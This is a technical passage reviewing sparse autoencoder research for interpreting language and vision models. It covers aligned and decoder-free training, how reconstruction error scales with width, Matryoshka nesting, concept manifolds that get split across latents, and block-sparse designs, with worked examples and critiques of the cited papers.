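If an activation consists only of latent i's own contribution, z times w_i, the encoder (ignoring biases) returns z times the score a_i. The encoder recovers the right strength when the score is 1 and half of it when the score is 0.5. If the score is 0, the latent cannot detect its own output. Multiplying the encoder vector by a factor and dividing the decoder vector by the same factor leaves the score unchanged. Unlike the score, cosine similarity ignores the lengths of both vectors.

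In published SAEs for Pythia 70M, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 2B, the scores formed two clusters, one near 1 and one near 0. Latents with higher scores were more likely to reappear in a second, independently trained dictionary (correlation 0.65) and had somewhat higher automated interpretability scores (correlation 0.32). Brzozowski and Chung call this pattern overlooked, but Bricken and colleagues had already used the same inner product, together with firing frequency and bias, to separate interpretable latents from a cluster that almost never fired and was hard to interpret.

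Aligned training makes every score equal to 1. It replaces the encoder vector with a free vector p_i of the same length and calculates the encoder vector from it:

$$v_i = p_i + \frac{1 - p_i\cdot w_i}{\lVert w_i\rVert^2}\,w_i$$

Take w = (0.6, 0.8) and p = (0, 1). Their inner product is 0.8, which is 0.2 short of the target of 1. Adding 0.2w to p gives v = (0.12, 1.16), so v·w = 1. Gradient descent adjusts p and w freely, and the formula restores the constraint at each step.

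When w has unit length, every permitted encoder vector is w plus a vector perpendicular to w. For a tied encoder, the perpendicular vector is zero. The separate encoder in the earlier example is also permitted, since (0, 1.25) = (0.6, 0.8) + (−0.6, 0.45), so aligned training can still cancel overlaps. But it saves almost no parameters, because the constraint removes only one number per latent, or 65,536 out of about 302 million weights for the widest Gemma SAE in the study.

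Brzozowski and Chung trained SAEs on 50 million tokens, using layer 8 of Pythia 160M and layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with roughly 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents. At matched L0, aligned ReLU SAEs had higher explained variance and cross-entropy scores than standard ones on both models, at every width and sparsity level. The gains for TopK and BatchTopK were clearest when many latents were active. Training on 500 million tokens gave similar results on Gemma.

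The effect on dead latents was larger. About 20% of latents died in standard ReLU SAEs with 4,096 latents, and almost none died with aligned training. P-annealing, a variant of the sparsity penalty that avoids some of the shrinkage caused by L1, left about 27% of latents dead by itself and almost none when combined with aligned training.

Stability was tested by training pairs of SAEs from different random seeds, matching each decoder vector with its nearest neighbour in the other dictionary, and averaging the cosine similarities. Aligned TopK SAEs on Gemma had higher average similarity than unaligned ones throughout training. This may be partly because they had fewer dead latents, since a decoder vector that stops training early keeps much of its random starting direction and would not be expected to match a vector in the other dictionary.

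The last test, spurious-correlation removal, is closer to practical use. The experimenter trains a classifier to predict a person's profession from text in which profession and gender are correlated, then sets the latents that encode gender to zero. If the SAE has separated the two concepts, the classifier becomes more accurate on balanced data. On Pythia, aligned SAEs did better at every sparsity level. On Gemma, standard SAEs were slightly ahead up to an L0 of about 110, and aligned SAEs led by a growing margin above that. Brzozowski and Chung suggest that alignment helps more when the SAE must be more selective. Their Gemma result is evidence for the opposite, because an SAE with a higher L0 is less selective.

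None of these tests measured absorption, and the constraint does not prevent it. In the mammal and pig example, the inner products are (f₁ − δf₂)·f₁ = 1 and f₂·(f₂ + δf₁) = 1, so even full absorption gives perfect alignment scores. The score also can't be used to spot bad latents when the constraint makes every latent score 1. Interpretability scores for the aligned SAEs would have helped show whether the constraint improves latents or only their alignment, but Brzozowski and Chung did not report them.

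They compared aligned training directly with tying on Pythia and Gemma, using 16,384 latents for each. Tying reduced the number of dead latents but worsened reconstruction, while aligned training reduced dead latents and improved reconstruction. Cunningham and colleagues, by contrast, saw no loss from tying on the residual stream. Dictionary width may explain some of the difference. Their main interpretability comparison used dictionaries twice as wide as the activation, while the dictionaries in the aligned training comparison were about 21 times as wide for Pythia and seven times as wide for Gemma. Wider dictionaries leave more overlaps for a separate encoder to cancel.

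The comparison also held the number of latents fixed, so the tied SAE had half as many weights as the untied one. With the same number of weights, it could have had 32,768 latents. A wider dictionary usually reconstructs better at the same L0, so the result shows that tying reduces accuracy for a fixed number of latents, but not for a fixed number of parameters. The same question arises for block-based designs that tie their weights, such as the Grassmannian featurizer.

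### Removing the decoder

Oursland (2026) argues in *Deriving Decoder-Free Sparse Autoencoders from First Principles* that an SAE needs no decoder. On this view, the decoder's real function is to prevent latents from dying or duplicating one another, which Oursland calls volume control. A training loss that prevented both directly would make reconstruction unnecessary.

The model is a single linear layer followed by ReLU. Its outputs u₁ to u_K are distances, so a low value means a good match and zero means a perfect one. The main term of the loss is

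$$L_{LSE} = -\log\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{-u_j}$$

which is low when at least one component is close to the input. The derivative of this loss with respect to u_j is

$$r_j = \frac{e^{-u_j}}{\sum_k e^{-u_k}}$$

In a mixture model, which treats each data point as coming from one of several components, r_j is the probability that component j produced the input. Distances of 0, 1 and 3 give probabilities of 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04. Component j learns from an input in proportion to r_j, much as in expectation-maximisation, the standard algorithm for fitting mixture models.

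By itself, this loss has a useless solution. The distances cannot be negative, so the loss is lowest when every component outputs zero for every input. Oursland adds two penalties to rule this out:

$$L = L_{LSE} - \lambda_{var}\sum_j \log \mathrm{Var}(u_j) + \lambda_{tc}\,\lVert \mathrm{Corr}(u) - I\rVert_F^2$$

The variance term becomes infinite if any component's output stops varying. The correlation term penalises components that rise and fall together.

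Only the formula for r_j follows strictly from the loss. The penalties come from an analogy with a term in the Gaussian mixture likelihood, the logarithm of the determinant of each component's covariance matrix. That term rewards small covariances, which prevents a component from becoming so broad that every input lies at almost zero distance from it. The new loss collapses in the same way, so the analogy still holds, but not for the reason Oursland gives. Oursland describes the term as preventing a component from shrinking to a point, but the term favors shrinking, and the likelihood grows without limit if a component shrinks onto a single data point.

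The experiments used MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images, and 64 components. With the main loss alone, all 64 died. Adding the variance penalty kept them all alive but left many strongly correlated. Adding the correlation penalty as well reduced the redundancy measure from 1,875 to 29. The two penalties without the main loss also kept every component alive and reduced redundancy equally well. Oursland did not report how well that version classified digits, so it remains unclear how much the main loss helps produce useful components.

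Against a standard SAE of the same width, the decoder-free model had about half the parameters and gave a simple classifier better information about the digits:

| | Decoder-free | Standard SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 50,240 | 101,200 |
| Classifier accuracy | 93.4% | 90.3% |
| Non-zero outputs | 17.2 of 64 | 32.2 of 64 |
| Mean squared error | 0.143 | 0.026 |

The same classifier reaches about 92% on the raw pixels. The SAE was a weak baseline because it was untuned and half of its latents were active. Both models also had far fewer components than the input's 784 pixels, unlike SAEs for language models.

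The sparsity figures are also misleading. In the decoder-free model, an output of zero means a perfect match, so 17 non-zero outputs mean that about 47 of the 64 components match each image perfectly, and the code is dense if matches are counted as active. The entropy of the responsibilities is consistent with this, since 3.85 is the value an even split among 47 components would give.

The reconstruction error in the table is harder to interpret because the model has no decoder. Oursland instead reconstructed the images with the transpose of the encoder, which was not trained for reconstruction. The error of 0.143 may therefore overstate how much information the code loses. Training a decoder afterwards on the frozen code would give a fairer estimate. Classifier accuracy cannot replace that estimate, because a classifier can identify the digit from a code that has lost most of the image.

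The penalties can be satisfied even when the code omits information in the activations. Suppose activations have three independent coordinates and a model has two components, one reading the first coordinate and one reading the second. Both components vary and they are uncorrelated, so the penalties are satisfied, but the code contains nothing about the third coordinate. A reconstruction loss would penalize this omission.

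Training loss is also a poor guide to quality here. In one comparison, the Adam optimiser reached a lower loss than plain gradient descent (−1,420 against −967), but classifier accuracy was slightly lower with Adam (93.1% against 93.5%).

Oursland also overstates what the decoder does in ordinary SAEs by claiming that reconstruction error revives dead latents. A ReLU latent that outputs zero on every input receives no gradient from that error, and most latents in a large SAE can die even though it has a decoder. Explicit penalties might help prevent this, even in an SAE that keeps its decoder, but Oursland did not test language-model activations or more than 64 components.

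Removing the decoder also limits interpretability work, because steering, removing a concept from an activation and calculating the cross-entropy score all require one. Using the encoder's transpose to write concepts back would make these possible again, but the transpose would then be a tied decoder whose vectors were trained only for detection.

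## Many latents with one decoder vector each

The usual way to give an SAE more capacity is to add latents to its dictionary, each with one decoder vector. This generally improves reconstruction, but the added latents do not always represent new concepts.

### How error falls with width

In 2024, Gao and colleagues measured how error depends on width in TopK SAEs trained on GPT-4 activations. With m latents, k of them active, the normalised squared error followed

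$$L(m,k) = e^{-0.50 + 0.26\ln k - 0.017\ln m - 0.042\ln k\,\ln m} + e^{-1.32 - 0.085\ln k}$$

For k = 50 this simplifies to

$$L(m,50) \approx 1.68\,m^{-0.181} + 0.19$$

The first term shrinks as the dictionary widens. The second is a floor that no width removes.

| Latents | Part that falls with width | Floor | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.48 |
| 131,072 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.39 |
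| 1,048,576 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| 16,777,216 | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.27 |

Doubling the width removes about 12% of the error that depends on width, and halving that error takes about 46 times as many latents. At 16 million latents, the size of the largest SAE in the study, the floor that widening can't remove makes up 70% of the remaining error. Activating more latents lowers the error without widening the dictionary. At a width of 131,072, going from 50 to 100 active latents lowers the error to 0.35. Reaching that error with 50 active latents would take a dictionary about 3.6 times as wide.

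Gao and colleagues had not expected a floor. They suggest that activations may contain some unstructured noise, which no dictionary can compress.

GPT-4's width exponent of 0.181 comes from a single layer, five sixths of the way through the model. In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) fitted the exponent separately at every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, using 844 SAEs from Gemma Scope. At the same relative depth, the exponent came within about 0.03 of GPT-4's. It was lower in the middle and final layers, so widening the dictionary helps less there. The best single predictor of the exponent was curvature, meaning how far neighbouring activations depart from a flat surface, which explained 93% of the variation between layers in the 9B model.

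Most layers had SAEs of only two widths, and the wider ones had different training budgets, so some of this pattern may come from training. Zaher and colleagues therefore also trained TopK SAEs on 150 synthetic datasets whose dimension and curvature varied independently. Dimension mostly determined how fast the error fell with width, and curvature mostly determined how much error remained at the largest width. When the data was exactly flat, the SAEs reconstructed it almost perfectly. Part of the error floor in real models may therefore arise because activations lie on curved surfaces, while any small set of decoder vectors spans a flat subspace.

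### The "millions of features" SAEs

The 2026 paper on Qwen3 by He and colleagues has "millions of interpretable features" in its title, but none of its SAEs has more than about 65,000 latents. The millions come from adding up many dictionaries. In Qwen3-1.7B, for example, 65,536 latents at three sites in each of 28 layers make 5.5 million. A concept that persists through the model can be counted once per layer. Anthropic had already trained a much wider single SAE in 2024, with 34 million latents, although only 12 million of them were alive.

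On Qwen3-1.7B, SAEs with 16,000 and 65,000 latents both explained a substantial share of the variance at nearly every layer. Raising L0 from 80 to 160 hardly changed explained variance but brought the model's predictions closer to the original ones. On the outputs of attention, the part of a layer that moves information between tokens, the wider SAEs preserved the model's predictions less consistently than the narrower ones. At one early layer they also explained unusually little variance.

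He et al. suggest feature splitting, absorption and harder optimisation as possible causes. Harder optimisation seems the most likely, because at the same L0 a wider dictionary's best possible fit is at least as good as a narrower one's.

He et al. gave little evidence that the latents are interpretable. They reported no automated interpretability scores and tested one refusal latent in each of two models. Adding that latent's decoder vector to the activations of Qwen3-4B raised refusals of unsafe prompts on one benchmark from 69% to 95%, but also raised refusals of safe prompts from 3% to 52%. This shows that the latent influences refusal, but it is weak evidence about the other latents.

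Gao and colleagues have better evidence that width improves latents. On GPT-2, wider SAEs were generally better at detecting each of 61 labelled concepts with a single latent. Simple token patterns also predicted latent activations best in SAEs with many latents and few active at once.

### What the extra latents represent

Some added latents represent new concepts. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) considers a simple case in which every concept is one direction that is either present or absent. An SAE with N latents does best by learning the N most frequent concepts. Doubling the width doubles the number of concepts it learns, and each new one is rarer than those before it. If concept frequencies follow a power law, the error also follows a power law in the number of latents.

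Other latents represent finer versions of concepts that the narrower SAE already represented, like the base64 latents Bricken and colleagues found. *Med-SegLens* (2026) describes the same pattern in a model that segments medical images. Its SAEs had dictionaries 8, 16 and 32 times as wide as the activation. The 8-times dictionary had broad, less interpretable latents, while the 32-times dictionary split concepts and had many more dead latents. The 16-times dictionary gave the best balance.

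A latent can also represent a combination of features. Suppose every activation represents one object, which has one of three colours and one of three shapes, and each colour and shape has its own perpendicular direction. Six latents can represent every object, with two active at a time. An SAE with nine latents can instead use one for each combination, such as "blue square", whose decoder vector is the sum of the blue and square directions. The reconstruction is equally good and L0 falls from 2 to 1. But no latent represents blue on its own, and a blue square and a blue circle have no latent in common. Adding a fourth shape would also take three new latents instead of one.

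*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, 2025) introduced two ways to find out what the latents of a wider SAE contain. The first, stitching, moves latents from a wider SAE into a narrower one. If the narrow SAE lacks a latent's concept, inserting that latent improves its reconstruction. If it already has a similar latent, adding another makes the reconstruction overshoot, but the new latent can replace the old one. Leask found latents of both types, so the narrow SAEs had missed some information, and part of the wider dictionary repeated what they already contained.

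The second is a meta-SAE, an SAE trained on another SAE's decoder vectors instead of on activations. In the example above, the unit-length vector for "blue square" is 0.71 times the blue direction plus 0.71 times the square direction. A meta-SAE with six latents, two of them active, could recover the colours and shapes from the nine combined vectors. Leask found that latents in real SAEs can often be broken down like this into latents from a smaller SAE.

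This is good evidence that widening a dictionary does not lead to a final list of indivisible concepts. It doesn't show that the smaller parts are the right units, since a network could treat "blue square" as one concept even if its direction is the sum of the directions for "blue" and "square". Leask recommends choosing the size of an SAE to suit the task.

### Matryoshka training

A Matryoshka SAE, named after the nested Russian dolls, tries to keep general concepts intact as the dictionary grows. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes it as several SAEs of increasing size trained at once inside a single dictionary. For chosen sizes m₁ < m₂ < … < m_n, the first m_i latents must reconstruct the activation by themselves:

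$$\hat{x}^{(i)} = b_{dec} + \sum_{j\le m_i} z_j\,w_j, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \sum_i \lVert x-\hat{x}^{(i)}\rVert_2^2$$

The usual sparsity rule still applies.

The mammal and pig example shows why this discourages absorption. A pig has the activation f₁ + f₂, where f₁ is the mammal direction. Suppose the smallest SAE contains only the mammal latent and the full SAE contains both the mammal and pig latents. With full absorption, the mammal latent does not fire on pigs, so the smallest SAE reconstructs nothing and has a squared error of 2. If the mammal latent fires, the error is 1. The full SAE can reconstruct the pig exactly either way. Absorption therefore adds 1 to the loss for every pig, an increase that would not occur in an ordinary SAE.

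*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) reports that this design separates concepts better and reduces absorption when concepts form a hierarchy. Reconstruction is somewhat less accurate because early latents have to serve several reconstructions and cannot specialise entirely in the last one. The smallest SAE in the nest is also narrow, so training pushes it to mix concepts, as Chanin and colleagues found with other narrow SAEs.

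According to *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), Matryoshka SAEs are among the best at detecting concepts with few latents, removing a chosen concept and removing spurious correlations. Their results hold steady or improve as the dictionary widens. But different training runs do not reliably produce the same useful latents.

Dalili and Mahdavi found a less consistent benefit on GPT-2. They compared SAEs with 24,576 latents on two absorption tests, one for the first letters of words and one for ten families of concepts, such as weekdays and countries. The table shows mean absorption, which measures how much other latents compensate when a concept's main latents fall short. Lower is better.

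| Test and SAE | L0 = 60 | L0 = 120 | L0 = 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First letters, TopK | 11.6% | 21.7% | 23.1% |
| First letters, BatchTopK | 9.1% | 25.3% | 32.4% |
| First letters, Matryoshka | 17.9% | 37.5% | 52.1% |
| Concept families, TopK | 49.2% | 52.7% | 54.3% |
| Concept families, BatchTopK | 48.8% | 55.2% | 65.9% |
| Concept families, Matryoshka | 32.0% | 46.4% | 59.4% |

Matryoshka SAEs had the most absorption of first letters at every L0, but the least absorption of concept families at an L0 of 60. Their lead on concept families at an L0 of 120 is uncertain because the TopK result varied by 18 percentage points between seeds, and TopK had less absorption at 240. Nested training may protect only concepts that the early latents learn, and a word's first letter might not be important enough to be one of them.

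The Matryoshka SAE's reconstruction was barely worse in this comparison. At an L0 of 120, its cross-entropy score was 99.6%, the same as TopK's and 0.1 points below BatchTopK's. It also had the highest automated interpretability score, 88.4% against 86.3% for TopK, despite its high absorption, so interpretability scores and absorption evidently measure different things.

### Covering a concept that has several dimensions

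Everything so far has assumed that a concept is a single direction. Dalili and Mahdavi ask how many decoder vectors an SAE needs for a concept that fills a subspace of D dimensions. Suppose the concept's contribution to the activation always has length t, at most k decoder vectors can be active for it at a time, and the error must never exceed ε. They prove that if k is less than D, the number of vectors N must satisfy

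$$N \ge C\left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(D-k)/k}$$

where C depends on D, on k and on the range of directions that the concept covers.

With D = 2 and k = 1, the concept is a circle and each decoder vector covers a line through its centre. If N lines are evenly spaced, every point on the circle is within 90/N degrees of the nearest line, so the largest error is t·sin(90°/N). Keeping the error within 0.1t takes 16 vectors, and keeping it within 0.01t takes 158. The exponent in the bound is 1, so cutting the error to a tenth takes about ten times as many vectors.

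With D = 3 and k = 1, the concept is a sphere and the exponent is 2. Each line now covers two small caps on opposite sides. For an error of 0.1t, the two caps make up 0.5% of the surface, so covering the sphere takes at least 200 vectors. For an error of 0.01t, they make up 0.005%, so it takes at least 20,000.

| Largest error | Circle (D = 2) | Sphere (D = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5t | 3 | at least 8 |
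| 0.1t | 16 | at least 200 |
| 0.01t | 158 | at least 20,000 |

These counts allow negative coefficients. Most SAEs do not, so each vector covers only half a line and the numbers roughly double.

The general proof uses the same idea. Any k vectors span a flat subspace, and N vectors provide at most about N^k such subspaces. Each comes within ε of a share of the concept proportional to (ε/t)^(D−k). Together they must cover the whole concept, so N^k times that share must exceed some constant, and taking the k-th root gives the bound on N. Activating more vectors lowers this bound considerably. On the sphere, going from one active vector to two reduces the exponent from 2 to 1/2.

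The bound disappears once k reaches D, because D vectors then form a basis and reconstruct every point exactly. This limits what the bound can explain about real SAEs, which usually have dozens or hundreds of active latents. Dalili and Mahdavi extend the bound to activations that contain several concepts, but k in that version counts every active vector, so with an L0 of 120 it applies only to concepts with more than 120 dimensions. By comparison, 14 dimensions were enough to capture 90% of the variance in GPT-2's activations on prompts containing words for times and dates.

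The bound also assumes that the concept takes every direction within some range. Weekdays might lie on a circle, but there are only seven, so seven latents could represent them exactly as fixed points, with one latent active at a time.

In practice, SAEs might still run short of active latents when many concepts are present. Dalili and Mahdavi tested this using TopK SAEs with 4,096 latents on synthetic activations that each combined four concepts with up to 16 dimensions. With an L0 of 64, a 16-dimensional concept was spread over about 32 latents, two per dimension, as expected when each axis needs one latent for each direction. With an L0 of 32, it was spread over about 647 latents, and the SAE explained only 47% of the variance within the concept's subspace instead of 93%. Four-dimensional concepts used about eight latents in both cases. The splitting was severe only for the largest concepts,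 and only when the SAE had too few active latents to represent them well.

### Why an L1 penalty rewards redundant directions

Dalili and Mahdavi's other result applies even when enough latents can be active. They show that adding directions to a complete basis lowers the usual L1-penalized loss, which they write as half the squared error plus an L1 penalty of weight λ.

The point (0.71, 0.71) lies on a circle of radius 1. With λ = 0.1 and a dictionary containing only the two axes, (1, 0) and (0, 1), the best code for this point sets both latents to 0.61, because the penalty shrinks each value by 0.1. The reconstruction term is 0.010 and the penalty is 0.121, for a total of 0.131. Adding the diagonal (0.71, 0.71) as a third decoder vector changes the best code to 0.9 for the new latent and zero for the others. The reconstruction term falls to 0.005 and the penalty to 0.090, for a total of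 0.095.

The axes can already represent anything the diagonal can, but reaching the point along them takes a total length of 1.41, compared with 1 along the diagonal. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that any new direction within the concept's subspace lowers the average loss in this way, provided λ is less than t/√D. They also show that an SAE with spare latents will not settle on exact copies of the basis vectors, because rotating a copy even slightly lowers the loss.

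The proof assumes that the concept occurs alone, that its values are spread evenly over a sphere and that every activation gets the best possible code. It also does not cover TopK, which has no L1 penalty. TopK may still favor using one latent instead of two for a concept, since this leaves one of the k active latents free for another concept.

### Would an SAE spend its latents this way?

An extra direction for an old concept takes up a latent that could have represented a new one. Michaud and colleagues model this choice. They assume that the frequency of the i-th most common concept is proportional to i^−(1+α) and that the loss on a concept with n latents falls as n^−β. If β is greater than α, the number of concepts found grows in proportion to the number of latents N. If β is smaller, it grows only as

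$$N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$$

because the SAE gains more by covering common concepts in finer detail. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, ten times as many latents would find only five times as many concepts. In one simulation, only the most common concept was a manifold, meaning a continuous curve or surface, and all the others were single directions. An SAE with 100 million latents found just 3 million concepts, because the manifold took most of the rest.

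Michaud and colleagues do not know whether real SAEs behave like this. They estimated α from how often latents in Gemma Scope fire. Firing frequency fell as a power of rank, with an exponent of 0.57 in one SAE and 0.74 in another, which they took to mean an α of about 0.5 to 0.7. But in their own formula the exponent equals 1 + α, so α would be negative and the model would predict no such problem. The estimate is also unreliable because splitting changes how often latents fire.

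Michaud and colleagues also trained SAEs on synthetic manifolds. On hollow spheres, where every point has the same length, the loss kept falling slowly as latents were added, even into the thousands. When the length varied between 0.5 and 2, the loss stopped falling at about two latents per axis, one for each direction. They consider varying lengths more realistic, because concepts occur at different strengths, and call this probably the strongest argument against the problem occurring in practice.

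This seems to conflict with Dalili and Mahdavi's theorem, in which extra directions help at any length above a minimum. The encoder may explain the difference. A ReLU latent fires when the activation extends far enough along its encoder vector. On a circle of fixed radius, that condition can select a short arc, but on a larger circle the same threshold selects a wider one. So a latent tuned to a narrow range of directions at one radius fires too broadly at a larger one. The theorem avoids this problem by assuming the best code for each activation. TopK may avoid it too, because if we ignore biases, multiplying an activation by a positive constant does not change which latents are largest, but Michaud and colleagues tested only ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs on these manifolds.

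### How trained SAEs represent curved concepts

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, looked for this kind of splitting in a language model. They distinguish three ways in which an SAE can represent a manifold:

- **Capture:** a small, fixed group of latents spans the manifold's subspace and is used for every point on it.
- **Shattering:** different latents cover different parts of the manifold, with little overlap.
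- **Dilution:** many overlapping latents share the work, and no small group accounts for the whole.

They first trained TopK SAEs on synthetic mixtures of 48 manifolds, including circles, spheres and spirals. The SAEs captured the manifolds best when about four latents were active. The manifolds shattered with fewer active latents and became diluted with more. A larger L0 therefore removes the need for splitting that the covering bound describes, but it does not make the SAE use a compact group of latents.

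Bhalla and colleagues ran their main experiment on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, where concepts such as weekdays, years, colours and temperatures form curves or surfaces. These shapes affect the model's behaviour. Moving an activation gradually from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday smoothly changed the probabilities of the model's answers. The researchers trained five types of SAE (L1, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka), with dictionaries 8 and 16 times as wide as the activation and sparsity levels of 64, 128 and 256. They analysed only the SAEs that explained more than 85% of the variance.

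For each manifold, latents were selected one at a time, always taking the one that explained the most remaining variance. Averaged over manifolds and architectures, explained variance kept rising well past the number of dimensions that the manifold occupied. The SAEs had diluted the manifolds by spreading them across more latents than their dimensions required.

Individual latents responded to limited parts of a manifold, a pattern Bhalla and colleagues call tiling. On the manifold of years, most SAEs had some latents that fired for years with a particular final digit and others that carried information about the decade. On the manifold of weekdays, different latents responded to different days. Dalili and Mahdavi found a similar pattern in a published SAE for Mistral 7B, where 77 latents responded selectively to the names of the twelve months.

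Neither of Dalili and Mahdavi's theorems fully explains these results. The covering bound does not apply because the SAEs had far more active latents than these concepts have dimensions, and an L1 penalty cannot explain why TopK SAEs tiled manifolds, since they were trained without one. The theorems show that splitting can be necessary or advantageous under certain conditions, but what causes it in trained SAEs is still an open question.

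Concepts that aren't curved can fragment too. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, point out that an ordinary SAE treats every patch of an image separately. Its loss would be the same if the patches were shuffled, so training doesn't favour using the same latent across a whole lawn or staircase. They added a term that encourages neighbouring patches to share part of their code, while a second part captures local detail. This recovered the true concepts better in 288 of 300 synthetic settings and gave more coherent latents on the vision model DINOv2, but reconstruction was somewhat worse. The decoder still had one vector per latent, so some fragmentation can be reduced without changing that design.

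Tiling can be useful, since a latent for Tuesday is easy to name and helps detect Tuesdays. But that latent does not show that Tuesday lies between Monday and Wednesday, and adding more of its decoder vector can push an activation off the circle instead of along it. To see the circle, a researcher has to find all the latents that belong to it.

Similarity between decoder vectors is a poor guide to which latents belong together, because latents that divide a manifold between them need not point in similar directions. For example, a latent for years ending in 7 and a latent for the 1990s could be almost perpendicular. Michaud and colleagues found few nearly identical decoder vectors in Gemma Scope, but this is weaker evidence against widespread tiling than it seemed.

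Bhalla and colleagues had more success with a statistical model of which latents fire together and which exclude each other. The model accounts for how often each latent fires and for indirect links through other latents. It grouped the latents for temperature, colour and political bias without using labels, and it found a previously unknown manifold for uncertainty in scientific measurements. Researchers can therefore keep one decoder vector per latent and recover the larger structure after training. Bhalla and colleagues still consider this a workaround, because latents that respond to several concepts make the boundaries between groups unclear.

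## Latents with several decoder vectors

Grouping latents after training is meant to reassemble concepts that the decoder has already split up. A block-based SAE instead builds the groups into the decoder, so a single latent with b coordinates can cover a circle or another small curved shape. Fel and colleagues trace this idea to older research on structured sparsity, including the group lasso, a statistical method from 2006 that keeps or drops variables in groups.

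### How a block works

For each block g, the encoder multiplies the activation by a small matrix E_g and adds a bias c_g, which gives b numbers. The sparsity rule compares the blocks by the norm (length) of these vectors and keeps the k longest:

$$p_g = E_g\,x + c_g, \qquad z_g = \begin{cases} p_g & \text{if } \lVert p_g\rVert_2 \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}, \qquad \hat{x} = \sum_g D_g\,z_g$$

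The columns of D_g are the block's decoder vectors.

Suppose three blocks of size 2 have the values (0.6, −0.8), (0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.3). Their norms are 1.0, 0.91 and 0.36. With k = 1, the rule keeps the first block, even though the largest single value is in the second. Both coordinates of the first block then go to the decoder unchanged. If its decoder vectors are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), the block contributes (0.6, −0.8, 0) to the reconstruction.

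A ReLU would turn the coordinates (0.6, −0.8) into (0.6, 0). With only non-negative coordinates, two perpendicular decoder vectors can represent just a quarter of their plane. Fel, Kowal and Byun report in *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers* that removing the ReLU mattered for every variant they built, and that the choice of variant mattered less than the block principle.

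Fel and colleagues also derive the principle from a probabilistic model. Each concept is present with probability q. If present, it is equally likely to lie anywhere in a b-dimensional ball of radius R. With Gaussian noise of variance σ², their most probable code minimises

$$\tfrac12\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\cdot(\text{number of active blocks}), \qquad \lambda = \sigma^2\ln\!\left(\frac{1-q}{q}\,\mathrm{vol}(R,b)\right)$$

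where vol(R, b) is the volume of the ball. The penalty counts blocks and ignores where the code lies inside each one. With q = 0.02, σ² = 0.01 and R = 2, activating a block costs 0.053 if it has one dimension and 0.074 if it has three, so a larger block has to remove more error to be worth using.

The exact penalty values are only a rough guide, because the volume depends on the units in which the coordinates are measured. The derivation also assumes that concepts occupy blocks, so it can show which penalty suits a network where this is true, but not whether it is true.

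### The axes inside a block are arbitrary

Take the block above, with the contribution (0.6, −0.8, 0), and replace its decoder vectors with (0.6, −0.8, 0) and (0.8, 0.6, 0). These span the same plane, but the coordinates are now (1, 0) instead of (0.6, −0.8). The contribution is the same, and so is the norm, so the selection rule makes the same choice. In general, for any rotation Q,

$$D_g\,z_g = (D_g Q^\top)(Q z_g), \qquad \lVert Q z_g\rVert_2 = \lVert z_g\rVert_2$$

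Reconstruction error and selection by norm therefore do not favour one set of axes over another. An L1 penalty would favour the second pair, because the sum of absolute values is 1 with those axes and 1.4 with the first pair. Without one, a researcher who labels the third coordinate of a block as if it were an ordinary latent may be describing an arbitrary result of initialisation.

Fel and colleagues interpret a block in two steps. They first take the norm of its code, which measures how strongly the concept is present, like the value of an ordinary latent. To see how the concept varies, they then apply principal component analysis (PCA) to the block's contributions on all the tokens where it fires. PCA finds the perpendicular directions along which the contributions vary most, and the coordinates along these directions don't depend on the axes that the block happened to learn.

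PCA doesn't guarantee meaningful axes. If the contributions are spread evenly around a circle, every direction in the plane has the same variance, so the principal components are arbitrary. The circle is still visible in a plot, but the angle around it describes each contribution better than either coordinate does. Dalili and Mahdavi acknowledge that finding a subspace does not provide an interpretable coordinate system within it, and that they often rely on manual inspection for interpretation.

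### Four designs

Fel and colleagues propose three block-sparse featurizers, and Dalili and Mahdavi propose the subspace-aware sparse autoencoder (SASA). All four have a linear decoder and compute the code in one pass.

| Design | Encoder | How it selects blocks | Additional constraint or penalty | Weights for m decoder vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | Separate | k largest norms | Limit on the total size of each block's decoder vectors | 2md |
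| Grassmannian | Transpose of the decoder, times one learned scale | k largest norms | Perpendicular unit vectors within each block | md |
| Group lasso | Separate | Learned threshold for each block | Penalty on the sum of the norms | 2md |
| SASA | Separate | k largest norms | Nuclear-norm penalty on each block | 2md |

The vanilla design is closest to a TopK SAE. A large code with small decoder vectors can make the same contribution as a small code with large ones, so without a constraint the norms could drift and distort the selection. Fel and colleagues therefore cap the size of each block's decoder vectors. They also initialize the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, which removes most dead blocks.

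The Grassmannian design ties the encoder to the decoder. Because the vectors within a block are perpendicular and have unit length, the code's norm is proportional to the length of the activation's projection onto the block's subspace. Gradient steps gradually erode these properties, so Fel and colleagues restore them every 20 steps. Different blocks can still overlap, and a tied encoder is no better at cancelling this overlap than at cancelling overlap between ordinary latents.

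In the group lasso design, a block whose code p_g has a norm below the block's threshold θ is set to zero, and the code of every other block is multiplied by 1 − θ/‖p_g‖. With θ = 0.2, the code (0.6, −0.8) becomes (0.48, −0.64). The penalty shrinks the code, as L1 does, but keeps its direction within the block. Subtracting 0.2 from the size of each coordinate would instead give (0.4, −0.6), which points in a different direction. The number of active blocks isn't fixed in advance, so Fel and colleagues apply the penalty only when that number exceeds a target.

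All three featurizers also have an auxiliary loss that trains the next k blocks by norm to reconstruct what the selected blocks missed.

### How SASA can leave dimensions unused

A designer has to choose b before knowing how many dimensions each concept needs. SASA gives every block the same size and adds a penalty that encourages it to use fewer dimensions:

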